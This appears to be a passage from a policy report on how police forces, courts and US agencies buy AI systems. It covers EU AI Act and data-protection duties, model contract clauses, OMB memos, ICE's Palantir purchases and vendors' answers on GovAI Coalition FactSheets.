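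A police force must complete a data protection impact assessment before it uses an AI system whose data processing poses a high risk, and it may also have to consult the data protection regulator. Under the GDPR, a controller must consult the regulator only if a high risk remains after its safeguards. The Law Enforcement Directive also requires consultation on new filing systems where the type of processing, especially with new technology, involves a high risk. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has six weeks to give written advice and can take another month for a complex case.

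As with the impact assessment, a police force must consult the regulator before processing starts, but not necessarily before signing the contract. A force could therefore sign, consult and then learn that it must remove the suspect module it has just paid for. Consulting while it is still considering two or three proposals would delay the purchase by up to ten weeks, but the force could then put the regulator's advice into the final contract.

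### Which police and court systems count as high-risk

The AI Act bans some police uses of AI. Since February 2025, nobody may use AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as behavior, reliability or movements.

The high-risk list covers uses one tier below the bans. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* identifies five police uses on the list: assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim, lie detection, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing someone's risk of offending when the assessment is not based solely on profiling, and profiling people during an investigation or prosecution. Facial recognition is listed separately, under biometrics. For courts, the list covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and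 law, or apply the law to a case.

The European Commission's original proposal also covered crime analytics, which is software that searches large crime datasets for patterns. The *Typology* recounts that the Council, which represents national governments, pushed for an exception, and crime analytics was removed from the list. The removal affects the imagined force because most of what it is buying is crime analytics.

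The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, use examples to try to clarify which systems are high-risk. As the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The examples below come from two pages of the Commission's online help service, *Law Enforcement* and *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

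| What the system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Links crimes with similar methods across police case files | No |
| Singles out possible suspects from witness descriptions and other personal data | Yes |
| Reads license plates to find particular vehicles | No |
| Assesses whether an informant or witness is credible | Yes |
| Estimates whether a defendant will reoffend | Yes |
| Drafts the reasoning of a judgment | Yes |
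| Transcribes a court hearing | No, but possibly yes if it also picks out the key arguments |
| Searches case evidence and builds a timeline for a judge | No |

The EU AI Act's high-risk classification is a poor guide to privacy because it depends on what a system does with data, however sensitive the data are. A crime-linkage tool, for example, uses descriptions of suspects and victims, including their physical traits and socio-demographic data, and a transcription tool may process testimony from a closed hearing. Both fall outside the high-risk rules, but data-protection laws still apply to them in full.

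The imagined system falls on both sides of the line, because its burglary module closely matches the crime-linkage example while its suspect module profiles people. For court software with several functions, the European Commission wants the combined system assessed rather than each module separately. If the same approach applies to police software, buying the two modules as one system would make the whole package high-risk. The Commission treats plate readers as focused on vehicles, but warns that stored plate data may reveal people's travel patterns. A feature that charts one suspect's journeys evaluates that person's movements, so it may well count as profiling, although using the cameras does not.

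Classification depends on the purpose the vendor states, so vendors have a reason to understate what their products are for. If the force buys only the burglary module and then uses it to rank suspects, the force may legally become the "provider" and take on the duties of the company that made the software. The original vendor must normally help by providing documents and technical access. But under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, a vendor is exempt from this duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the vendor's terms could therefore leave the force with a provider's duties but without the original vendor's documents. The call should ask each vendor to classify every module in writing, with reasons, and the contract should bar new uses until both sides have reviewed them.

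### What the vendor supplies and what the force must do

For the suspect module, the vendor must prepare several documents, including technical documentation and instructions for use. The technical documentation describes the system's design, data and testing in detail. The vendor writes it for regulators and has no general duty to show it to customers. Customers get the instructions for use, which must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", according to RGPD's copy of the rule, *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*. The instructions cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and how staff can oversee it. Where appropriate, they also cover its performance for particular groups and information about its training data.

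Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* also lists requirements for the vendor to put the system through a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. For police and court systems that don't use biometrics, the mark is limited evidence of compliance because the vendor carries out the assessment itself, with no outside body involved. A CE mark on the suspect module would mean that the vendor had declared its own product compliant. The procurement directive's duty to verify doubtful proof is useful here, and the force can ask for the test results behind the declaration.

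The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the main duties of the force itself as the "deployer", the body that uses the system. The force must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and ensure that its input data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the regulator, though it need not reveal sensitive operational data. It must also use the vendor's information when it writes its data protection impact assessment. This gives it a good argument for demanding the instructions with the proposal, because instructions that arrive with the software come too late to influence the choice.

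The force must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". In the imagined purchase the vendor hosts the software, so the force may not control the logs unless the contract gives it control. These logs record how the AI operated but may not show which officer searched for whom. The force needs records of both, and six months would be too short for police misuse discovered a year later.

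Stricter rules apply if the system can also search recorded video for a known suspect's face. The force must request authorization within 48 hours at the latest from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. If the authority refuses, the force must stop the use and delete the personal data linked to it. Authorization is not required for first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts tied to the crime. The software therefore has to be able to find and delete everything that came from one search. Buyers can easily test this function before purchase, and adding it later would probably be expensive.

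The European Commission's *Article 27* also requires a public body to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses most high-risk systems. This assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, who might be affected, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what happens when something goes wrong. It is broader than a data protection impact assessment because it covers harms that can occur even when every record is accurate and lawfully stored, such as an arrest after a system wrongly names someone as a suspect. The European Union now expressly lets a deployer reuse or cross-refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment, but copying that assessment alone would leave out the risk of wrongful arrest.

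### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July the European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the group that includes police and court systems, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The Commission had wanted the date to depend on when the standards became available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on a fixed date, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

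A vendor that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system in the EU before the December 2027 date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, this grace period ends on August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed.

A force that signs a five-year contract in early 2027 could therefore use the suspect module for more than three years before the vendor has to produce any of the high-risk documents. The vendor would also have a reason to avoid design changes, including ones that would make the system safer. The force can close this gap by requiring the documents from the first day of the contract. It should at least require the vendor to comply by August 2030 at the vendor's expense, since the contract would run until 2032.

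The data-protection laws have no such delay. Everything the Law Enforcement Directive requires already applies to the imagined purchase.

### A register with a closed section

The AI Act creates an EU database of high-risk systems. Vendors register their products, and public bodies register their use of them. A public body may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the database. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a closed section. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can see this section, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. For police systems, those authorities would usually be the data protection regulators.

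The closed entries are also shorter. Combining that rule with the lists in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* gives the following comparison.

| Information | Police system | System that helps a judge apply the law |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, product and purpose | Closed section | Public |
| Data the system uses and how it works | Left out | Public |
| Instructions for use | Left out | Public |
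| Summary of the fundamental rights assessment | Left out | Public |
| Summary of the data protection assessment | Left out | Public, where there is one |

Even a regulator with access to the closed section would have to ask the police force for the two assessments. Secrecy about a particular investigation is easier to justify than withholding a short description of the data from regulators. The closed section also seems to cover some court tools, because the European Commission lists reoffending scores for criminal courts under law enforcement. A European counterpart of COMPAS might therefore never appear in the public register.

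The burglary module would not appear in either section, because it is not on the high-risk list. If a vendor considers a listed system exempt, for instance because it only does preparatory work, the vendor must still register it. However, in July the European Union shortened those entries too.

The July postponement delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the registration rules, so there is probably little to register before December 2027. The force can still publish its own assessments, with operational details removed, when it announces the contract.

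### The model clauses

A buyer can start from the EU's model contractual clauses for AI when writing these rules into a contract. The clauses grew out of standard terms that the city of Amsterdam developed for buying algorithmic systems. Amsterdam separated three kinds of openness: information about how the vendor developed the system and what choices it made, technical details that an auditor can inspect, and explanations of individual results. This was a practical way to handle trade secrecy, because a vendor that would never publish its model might still show it to an auditor in confidence.

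A group of public buyers and experts published the EU version of the model clauses in 2023, with the Commission's support, and updated it in March 2025 to match the final AI Act. It now includes a full version for high-risk systems, a lighter one for other systems, and a commentary. Buyers can choose whether to use the clauses, which they attach to a main contract.

The full version turns the AI Act's requirements into contractual obligations to the buyer. *Beyond the Buzzwords*, O'Connell's guide for procurement officers, describes clauses on risk management, data quality, documentation, transparency and human oversight. A vendor that trained the suspect module on old arrest records would have to show where the records came from and how it had checked them for bias. The AI Act alone would require the vendor to provide most of that evidence to a regulator, but the clauses also require it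 to provide the evidence to the police force, which can sue or withhold payment if it doesn't.

The clauses separate the buyer's data sets from those of the vendor and third parties. The buyer keeps its rights in its own data, and the vendor may use that data only to perform the contract unless the parties agree otherwise in an annex. Such an annex deserves careful reading, since a vendor could use it to regain permission to develop products with the buyer's data. The clauses also let the buyer audit the vendor, which helps fill the gap left by the Law Enforcement Directive.

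The vendor must also help the buyer explain individual results, including the main factors behind each result and what change in the input would have led to a different one. Eric Loomis lacked this kind of explanation when he challenged his COMPAS scores in Wisconsin.

The model clauses deliberately omit price, liability, delivery and the applicable law, which belong in the main contract. O'Connell also stresses that duties under the GDPR remain separate, and the same is true of duties under the Law Enforcement Directive. The police force still has to add a processor contract, retention periods, police access logs and the deletion of sealed or expired records. The model clauses alone would leave the force with a well-documented AI system but no deadline for deleting, for example, a witness's phone data.

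The clauses could make the most difference for the burglary module. The AI Act imposes almost no obligations on its vendor, but the force can still choose the full version of the clauses and require the documentation by contract. Vendors may charge more for it or decline to bid, so the force should ask about this during market research.

No police force or court seems to have published an example of using the EU clauses, so their value for such purchases is untested. Even Amsterdam's AI procurement strategy was still in a testing phase according to *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025), and the city was still learning how to evaluate vendors against its own ethical guidelines. The strategy also asks vendors to show how they will involve residents. This would be difficult for software that looks for burglars, but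 vendors could involve residents in the software's rules on victims' data.

### Should buyers do a regulator's work?

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, is a prominent critic of relying on procurement to control AI. In his view, public buyers usually lack the technical knowledge to set and check the necessary limits. They also have a conflict of interest, because they want to use the technology they are supposed to restrain. When a clause calls for "appropriate" measures, the vendor may in practice decide what is appropriate. He would give that decision to an independent authority.

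O'Connell credits Sanchez-Graells with shaping the guide's approach, but sees the model clauses as a starting point for officers. The guide acknowledges much of the criticism, since it leaves officers to translate the clauses into measurable requirements and raises the question of how. Its implicit defense is that governments are buying AI now, and a buyer with imperfect clauses is better placed than one with the vendor's standard terms. Berkeley's experience with Flock supports this, since the city's own lawyers and oversight board found serious problems in the draft contract without any AI regulator.

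Berkeley, however, had a board whose job was to object. The hypothetical police force would be checking itself, and the people in its case files could rarely enforce the contract because they are not parties to it. From December 2027, the AI Act will provide an outside authority for high-risk systems, but it will mostly act after the vendor has approved its own product. The Act provides almost no outside oversight of the burglary module.

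The Law Enforcement Directive's prior consultation comes closest to what Sanchez-Graells wants, because it involves an independent regulator before the system is used and does not depend on the AI Act's list. The regulator would still need staff who understand the software, and six weeks is not long to examine it. But it could reject "appropriate" as too vague an answer, while a police force eager to start using the system might accept it.

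## United States federal purchasing rules

Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires a federal agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it develops or procures technology that handles identifiable information about the public. The assessment can therefore still change what the agency buys. A European police force, by contrast, must assess privacy risks before it uses a system, which may be months after the purchase. US agencies have published some assessments years late, and the public has few ways to make them comply.

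### The older privacy duties

The federal assessment must describe what choices people have about their information, in addition to the usual account of data and safeguards. A senior information officer reviews the document, and the agency then publishes it if practicable. The agency may withhold parts for security reasons or to protect classified, sensitive or private information. Guidance from 2003 (M-03-22) treats information as sensitive if it could damage a law enforcement effort or a company's competitive interests. An agency buying a proprietary police product could withhold much of the assessment under that definition, but it would still have to complete one. M-03-22 also requires a new assessment when a change to an existing system, such as a merger of databases, creates new privacy risks.

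The Privacy Act of 1974 requires an agency to publish a system-of-records notice in the Federal Register when it creates or changes a system of records, regardless of the date of any purchase. A system of records is a group of records that an agency searches by name or another personal identifier. The notice lists the kinds of people and records covered, how long the agency keeps the records, and the "routine uses" for which it may disclose them to others. People get 30 days to comment on a new routine use.

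Under the Privacy Act, law enforcement agencies must publish a notice for each system of records, but they can leave out the sources of the data and exempt many systems from people's right to see and correct their records. If a contractor runs a system of records for an agency, the contract must apply the act's rules to the contractor. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, which is a serious limit where the agency enforces immigration law. Because a notice describes records rather than software, an agency can also buy a powerful new search tool and rely on an old notice.

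Agencies have faced few consequences for late privacy impact assessments. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) published the first assessment of its program for monitoring immigrants outside detention in 2023, about twenty years late, according to *New ICE Privacy Impact Assessment Shows All the Ways the Agency Fails* (Wiener, 2023). Wiener's employer, EPIC, has sued over missing assessments for other federal projects, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 and 2019 that EPIC lacked standing.

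### The two memos of April 2025

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued two memos on AI on April 3, 2025. Memo M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI. Memo M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers how they buy it. They replaced two memos from the Biden administration, and Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both administrations' rules to the same decade of advocacy. Both 2025 memos still seem to be in force. (Federal documents since late September 2026 may say "super intelligence" where the memos say AI.)

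M-25-22 sets several terms that matter for personal data:

- The vendor may collect and keep agency data only when reasonably necessary for the contract's purposes.
- The contract must permanently ban the vendor from using non-public agency data, or the system's outputs, to further train "publicly or commercially available" AI without the agency's explicit consent.
- The agency must be able to test the system regularly, using data that the vendor cannot see.
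- The agency's privacy officials must take part from the planning stage, before the call for proposals.

Few city contracts have a training ban this clear, but this one has gaps. A vendor could argue that a model built for one customer is not commercially available. The ban also covers only training, so it may not stop a vendor from studying the data to plan its next product. M-25-21 recommends a broader ban, under which vendors could not use the data to "train or improve" their commercial products without permission. A careful buyer would copy that wording. Neither memo sets a retention period, and agencies need only consider requiring notice of new AI features.

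While comparing proposals, agencies must test the products "to the greatest extent practicable". They must also include contract terms that protect against lock-in, such as a right to move data to another vendor.

M-25-21 adds duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, privacy or safety. It treats many police and court uses as high-impact by default, including identifying suspects, forecasting crime, tracking vehicles over time and informing bail decisions. Before deploying such a system, the agency must test it and complete an AI impact assessment. Someone who was not involved in developing the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and, when appropriate, offer people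 a human review of decisions that harm them.

| Duty | When it is due | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy impact assessment | Before the agency develops or buys the system | The assessment, except withheld parts |
| System-of-records notice | When the agency creates or changes a system of records | The notice |
| AI impact assessment | Before it deploys high-impact AI | Nothing, unless the agency chooses to publish |
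| Inventory of AI uses | Every year | A public version |
| Waivers, and decisions that a presumed high-impact use is not one | When the agency makes them | A summary with reasons |

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and reconsider it every year. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable.

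Neither memo covers AI in a national security system, a legal category for intelligence, military and classified systems. An ordinary police database doesn't fall into this category just because the agency describes its work as vital to national security. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from M-25-22 and from the high-impact rules. Outsiders can do little if an agency misapplies the rules, because M-25-21 creates no rights for the public.

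### The 2026 clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies share, has since written its own clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general. In June 2026, according to the law firm PilieroMazza, GSA narrowed the clause to GSA contracts in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, processes government data. The June draft imposed data protection duties (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026) but let vendors leave trade secrets out of the required documentation (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Palantir and other companies still objected in August (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*,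 2026).

GSA issued the clause around October 1 without waiting for formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). It took effect on October 19, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

If the final text kept the June scope, the clause doesn't cover most plate readers, face-matching systems and conventional risk scores, because they don't use language models. It could cover a case-analysis platform that uses a language model to summarize files, if an agency buys the platform through GSA.

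### How ICE bought ImmigrationOS

In April 2025 ICE bought a prototype of ImmigrationOS, a Palantir system for choosing whom to arrest, tracking people who leave the country on their own, and managing deportations. It did so by adding the work to a September 2022 order for the case-management system that its criminal investigators use. The original order was worth about $17 million, according to Wancore's *ICE is paying Palantir $30 million to build ImmigrationOS surveillance platform*, a repost of a WIRED article. The addition cost $30 million.

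ICE's official notice, *Investigative Case Management* (2025), published on April 17, dates the award to April 11 and lists "Urgency" as the legal authority. The order uses Palantir's contract on a GSA schedule, a catalog of approved vendors that works much like a British framework agreement. An agency ordering from a schedule normally considers several vendors but can limit the order to one if it justifies this in writing.

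ICE wrote that it had an "urgent and compelling" need and that Palantir was the "only source" able to meet it in time, according to Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025). ICE reasoned that Palantir's software was already processing the necessary data and had a security approval that can take months to get, according to OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*. ICE also attributed the urgency to two of the president's executive orders, though one dates from 2017.

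One privacy argument for staying with Palantir is that a second vendor would have needed its own access to sensitive records. But nearly all of the company's advantages came from its earlier ICE contracts. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) argues that dependence on a vendor cannot automatically justify more dependence, and suggests that the award may have broken federal competition law. The legality of the award probably depends on whether the urgency was real, which no court seems to have decided.

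ICE's plans for the underlying case-management system make the urgency argument look weaker. The agency held an industry day in June 2023 and received more than fifty responses when it asked vendors for information in July 2024. In June 2025 it still announced that it expected to choose Palantir without a competition, according to OrangeSlices' *DHS to sole-source Investigative Case Management (ICM) system contract to Palantir*. ICE needed the system by September 2026. Palantir could deliver in ten months, while rivals needed at least 18 to 24. A rival that started by March 2025 could have finished an 18-month project on time, so the deadline excluded others partly because ICE waited. According to the June notice, the existing platform had only a "Moderate" federal security rating and needed a "High" one to comply with security requirements, although ICE had cited the platform's security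 approval two months earlier as a reason to skip competition.

ICE awarded Palantir another $29,898,236 to maintain ImmigrationOS, again without competitive bidding, according to OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) sole source support*. Voidly's (2026) copy of the federal spending record shows that the government had committed $150.7 million to the whole order, including the case-management work, by April 2026.

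M-25-22 covers contracts from calls for proposals issued on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after the memo. ICE made the second ImmigrationOS award five days earlier, on September 25, according to Jamison (2025), in *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support*. The timing was probably a coincidence, because the order's yearly periods end on September 25. The memo also applies when an agency uses an option to extend an older contract, so any later extension should have brought the order under the rules. But the memo does not mention modifications that add new work, which is how ICE first bought ImmigrationOS, so an agency could still argue that the memo does not cover such a purchase.

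Federal agencies have continued to buy without competition. In May 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, published a justification for a department-wide Palantir agreement, which GovDash's *Limited Sources Justification DHS Wide Palantir Blanket Purchase Agreement* summarizes. In October ICE canceled a competition for a visa-vetting system worth $5 million to $10 million and moved the system to Palantir's Foundry. Tang (2026) reports in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* that the justification gave no price or schedule and that problems found in a 2022 audit of the records remained unresolved.

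### The missing privacy documents

ICE does not seem to have published a privacy impact assessment for ImmigrationOS. According to Wancore, the assessment for the underlying case-management system dates from 2016. The ACLU points out that it covers "investigative research" to build cases against individuals. The older system mainly serves criminal investigators, whereas ImmigrationOS serves deportation officers and adds functions for choosing targets. Under M-03-22, changes like these would normally call for a new assessment, though ICE might argue that the 2016 assessment is enough because ImmigrationOS runs on the same platform.

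It is harder to judge whether ImmigrationOS complies with the Privacy Act. Older notices under the act may cover records that it takes from other ICE systems, but they may not permit every transfer from other agencies.

A related Palantir app, ELITE, has had more scrutiny. It maps possible deportation targets, compiles a dossier on each, and gives a "confidence score" for the person's address. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not establish whether ICE bought ELITE as part of ImmigrationOS or separately. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that DHS never published the app's required privacy assessment. A former senior DHS official told Loftus that ELITE had not gone through the usual privacy review. An ICE officer said that new hires could open the app before their background checks were complete.

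ICE's ELITE tool reportedly uses addresses from the federal health department. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues ask whether ICE therefore had to follow the rules on computer matching, which require a formal agreement, notice to the people affected, and a chance for them to verify the data. Those rules mainly cover checks on federal benefits and federal employees, so they may not apply to deportation. The Privacy Act's ordinary limits on disclosure would still apply to records about citizens and permanent residents.

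DHS did list ELITE in its public AI inventory of January 2026. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) counts 238 uses in the inventory, 55 of them classed as high-impact. Another 49, including ELITE, were presumed high-impact, but DHS decided they were not. Its reason in ELITE's case was that the app's outputs are not "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects. This is hard to reconcile with the app's reported use in choosing neighborhoods for raids. More than 80% of the inventory's risk-management fields also appear to be empty.

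The high-impact label did not guarantee that an agency would assess a tool before deploying it. FedScoop reported that ICE was using Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app that DHS classed as high-impact, while the app's impact assessment was still unfinished. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the minimum safeguards to high-impact tools or stop using them.

In December 2025, DHS reportedly ordered staff to label all future privacy threshold analyses as drafts so that it could refuse public-records requests for them, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts*. DHS uses these short forms to decide whether a system needs a full assessment. Without them, nobody outside the department can check why a full assessment is missing.

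ICE could have acted quickly and still set conditions. For example, it could have bought the prototype in April and made the September payment depend on a completed privacy assessment.

### What the FBI's security policy covers

State and local buyers don't have to follow the OMB memos. But agencies that use information from the FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) division, and vendors that handle it for them, must follow the *CJIS Security Policy*. The division runs national databases of fingerprints, criminal histories and wanted people.

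| Subject | What the policy requires | What the contract still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Individual accounts, login with more than a password, and access logs | Which outside agencies may search local data, and for what reasons |
| Encryption | Approved encryption when data travels or sits outside secure premises | Who holds the keys |
| Personnel | Fingerprint-based background checks, security training and a signed agreement for contractors | Which vendor employees need access at all |
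| Retention | Logs kept for at least a year, and secure destruction of discarded drives | When to delete the records themselves |
| Secondary use | Limits on what contractors may do with FBI-supplied data | Product development and AI training with everything else |

The policy strictly limits who can access the data. If ELITE contains this kind of FBI information, for instance, giving officers access before their background checks would clearly breach the policy.

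The main gap in the FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy is that it covers only criminal justice information, such as an FBI record about a wanted person. A city's own plate scans do not fall into that category just because police collect them, so the policy does not limit what a license-plate vendor does with scans of innocent drivers. The FBI also does not certify products, so "CJIS compliant" in a proposal is the vendor's own claim. A buyer should make compliance a mandatory security requirement and write separate clauses on purpose, retention and secondary use.

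### Buying data instead of collecting it

An agency can also buy personal data that it could not easily collect itself. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's location history from the phone company. Agencies have argued that the ruling does not apply to location data that brokers sell. Purchases can also bypass local policy. Cook County, Illinois, limits cooperation with ICE on civil immigration cases, but ICE can still obtain the county's jail records through companies such as LexisNexis, according to TechSpot.

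In August 2026, ICE planned to pay LexisNexis millions of dollars for continued access to data that the agency can feed into a Palantir platform, according to *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026). In September, ICE awarded a disputed surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters, another large seller of data, according to *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026).

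M-03-22, an older privacy rule, requires an agency to conduct a privacy impact assessment when it systematically adds purchased personal data to its own systems, but not when staff occasionally look someone up in a broker's database. A regular feed from LexisNexis into a Palantir platform would seem to require an assessment. The data terms in M-25-22 do little for people whose data an agency has bought, because they protect the agency's data from its vendor.

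OMB asked for public comments on commercially available data in October 2024 but does not seem to have issued a policy in response. Dempsey, a law lecturer at UC Berkeley, warns in *OMB seeks input on policies for commercially available data and AI* that such data may be wrong or incomplete, and that people need a way to challenge decisions based on it. He wants calls for proposals to make this a core feature of the system and to stop vendors from using trade secrecy to block challenges. A buyer could start by requiring the broker to give the source and date of every record. An officer could then see that an address came from a six-year-old utility bill, and the person arrested there could point this out.

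Local governments can act earlier, when they sign contracts for jail and police software. The contract could bar the vendor from providing the records, or anything derived from them, to any data broker or other company that resells access. A ban only on selling the data would be too narrow, because the vendor might license access instead.

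## What vendors disclose when governments ask: the GovAI Coalition FactSheet

The federal memos do not bind state and local governments, many of which lack the staff to write their own rules for buying AI. Since March 2024 they have been able to send vendors a shared form, the AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions about an AI product. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments led by San José, California, wrote the form and keeps a registry of completed ones.

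The GovAI Coalition began after San José's staff asked companies in 2023 how their products handled privacy and used data, and the companies hesitated to explain, according to the coalition's own history, *Government AI Coalition*. Staff in other governments had the same complaint. About 50 agencies came to the first meeting that November, and the coalition has since grown to more than 600 public bodies. San José's city council has voted unanimously to turn it into an independent nonprofit, according to Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*.

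### How agencies use the form

The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) compares the FactSheet to the nutrition facts on a food package. A purchasing officer asks the vendor to complete it during the purchase, and the official who reviews AI systems uses it to decide whether the product meets the agency's needs. A vendor can also submit a FactSheet before anyone has asked to buy, so agencies browsing the registry can find its product and compare it with others.

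The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, an early version of the form, warned vendors that their answers might become public. In the coalition's *General Vendor Information*, a sign-up form that has since closed, vendors joining the registry also pledged to keep their FactSheets up to date and to volunteer information, so that governments could tell residents how they use AI.

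No law requires vendors to submit a FactSheet, but they must do so before they can join the coalition or sell to some of its members. The coalition mainly checks that each form is complete and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are accurate or useful.

The FactSheet also assumes that the agency has already decided it wants this kind of product. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Starter Guide* covers that earlier decision. It advises agencies to decide which uses of AI they will not accept, and to confirm with their departments, particularly public safety, that none of those uses is already under way.

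### What it asks about personal data

The table compares the questions in the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* with the eight types of privacy requirement that a buyer might put in a contract.

| Type | What the FactSheet asks | What a police force or court still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | What the system's inputs are | Which inputs identify people, and which of them the buyer can turn off |
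| Purpose | What the system does and why | Whether the software can block other uses |
| Retention | Nothing | How many days the system keeps each type of record |
| Access and sharing | The default settings of any features that customers can configure | Which outside agencies can search the data |
| Secondary use | What data trained the system, and how often the vendor adds more | Whether this buyer's data will train or improve any product |
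| Location and security | Which data protection frameworks and certifications the vendor has | Where the servers are, and who holds the encryption keys |
| Logging | Nothing about users' searches | Whether the log shows who searched for what, and why |
| Deletion at exit | Nothing | When the vendor deletes its copies, and how it proves this |

The question about default settings may be the most useful one for a police buyer. If Flock had answered it fully, Mountain View might have learned about statewide lookup before the first camera went up. Another question is whether customers can stay on the current model when the vendor releases a new one. That partly covers unwanted upgrades, but a vendor can add a sharing feature without changing the model.

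The question headed "Data Protection" is much less useful. It requires only a list of frameworks and certifications, and it includes CJIS as an example of a certification, although the FBI does not certify products under that policy. A vendor could give a long, truthful list without revealing how long it keeps records.

Some of these gaps come from how the coalition divided its work. Besides the FactSheet, it wrote a model vendor agreement with ten provisions on subjects such as performance, bias, human oversight and auditing. The 2024 guide places privacy terms outside the scope of that agreement and links to a sample privacy addendum. The coalition began because vendors would not answer questions about privacy, but an agency that misses the link could complete both the FactSheet and the agreement without discussing data retention.

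### What 39 completed forms contained

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues published the first systematic study of vendors' answers, *Disclosure or Marketing?*, in April 2026. They analyzed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, including some that are not public. (The coalition had hoped to have 200 by March 2025.) They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each.

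Two of the researchers scored the forms with a rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group. An answer gets 1 point if it reveals little or nothing relevant, 2 if it gives partial information, and 3 if it gives specifics. They scored four subjects: intended use, governance, training data, and testing. For each subject, they read only the answers where a vendor would be expected to discuss it. They scored separately, then settled disagreements by discussion.

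Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score of 3. To get a 3, a vendor had to name specific tasks and say which uses were inappropriate or untested, according to TechBetter's *New research*, a summary by one of the study's co-authors. A police force could use an answer like that to write the purpose clause of its contract.

On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, 10 got a 2, and the remaining seven got a 3. One vendor of software that detects objects in city images wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed.

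The middle scores can hide a privacy problem. One vendor trained a permit-review tool on old project files shared by city permitting departments, but did not name the cities. Permit files may well contain applicants' names and addresses, so a buyer should ask whether those cities knowingly allowed the vendor to train on them, and whether the vendor will train the next version on the buyer's own files.

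Answers about performance were worse. Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance. Some, for example, named word error rate, a standard measure of a transcription tool's mistakes, but left out the rate itself, so a court choosing a transcription tool could not use the answer to judge accuracy.

Vendors that reported a figure usually described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". None had used a public dataset, so a buyer could not repeat the test or compare two vendors on the same data. No answer about performance metrics earned a 3. One office chatbot vendor candidly reported precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%, but earned only a 2 because it did not explain the test.

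Some vendors answered the performance question with business benefits. One claimed a 70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time. Police buyers have particular reason to test such claims, because a 2024 study by Ian Adams and colleagues, which Kuehnert and colleagues cite, found that AI did not make police report writing faster.

### How far the results apply to police and courts

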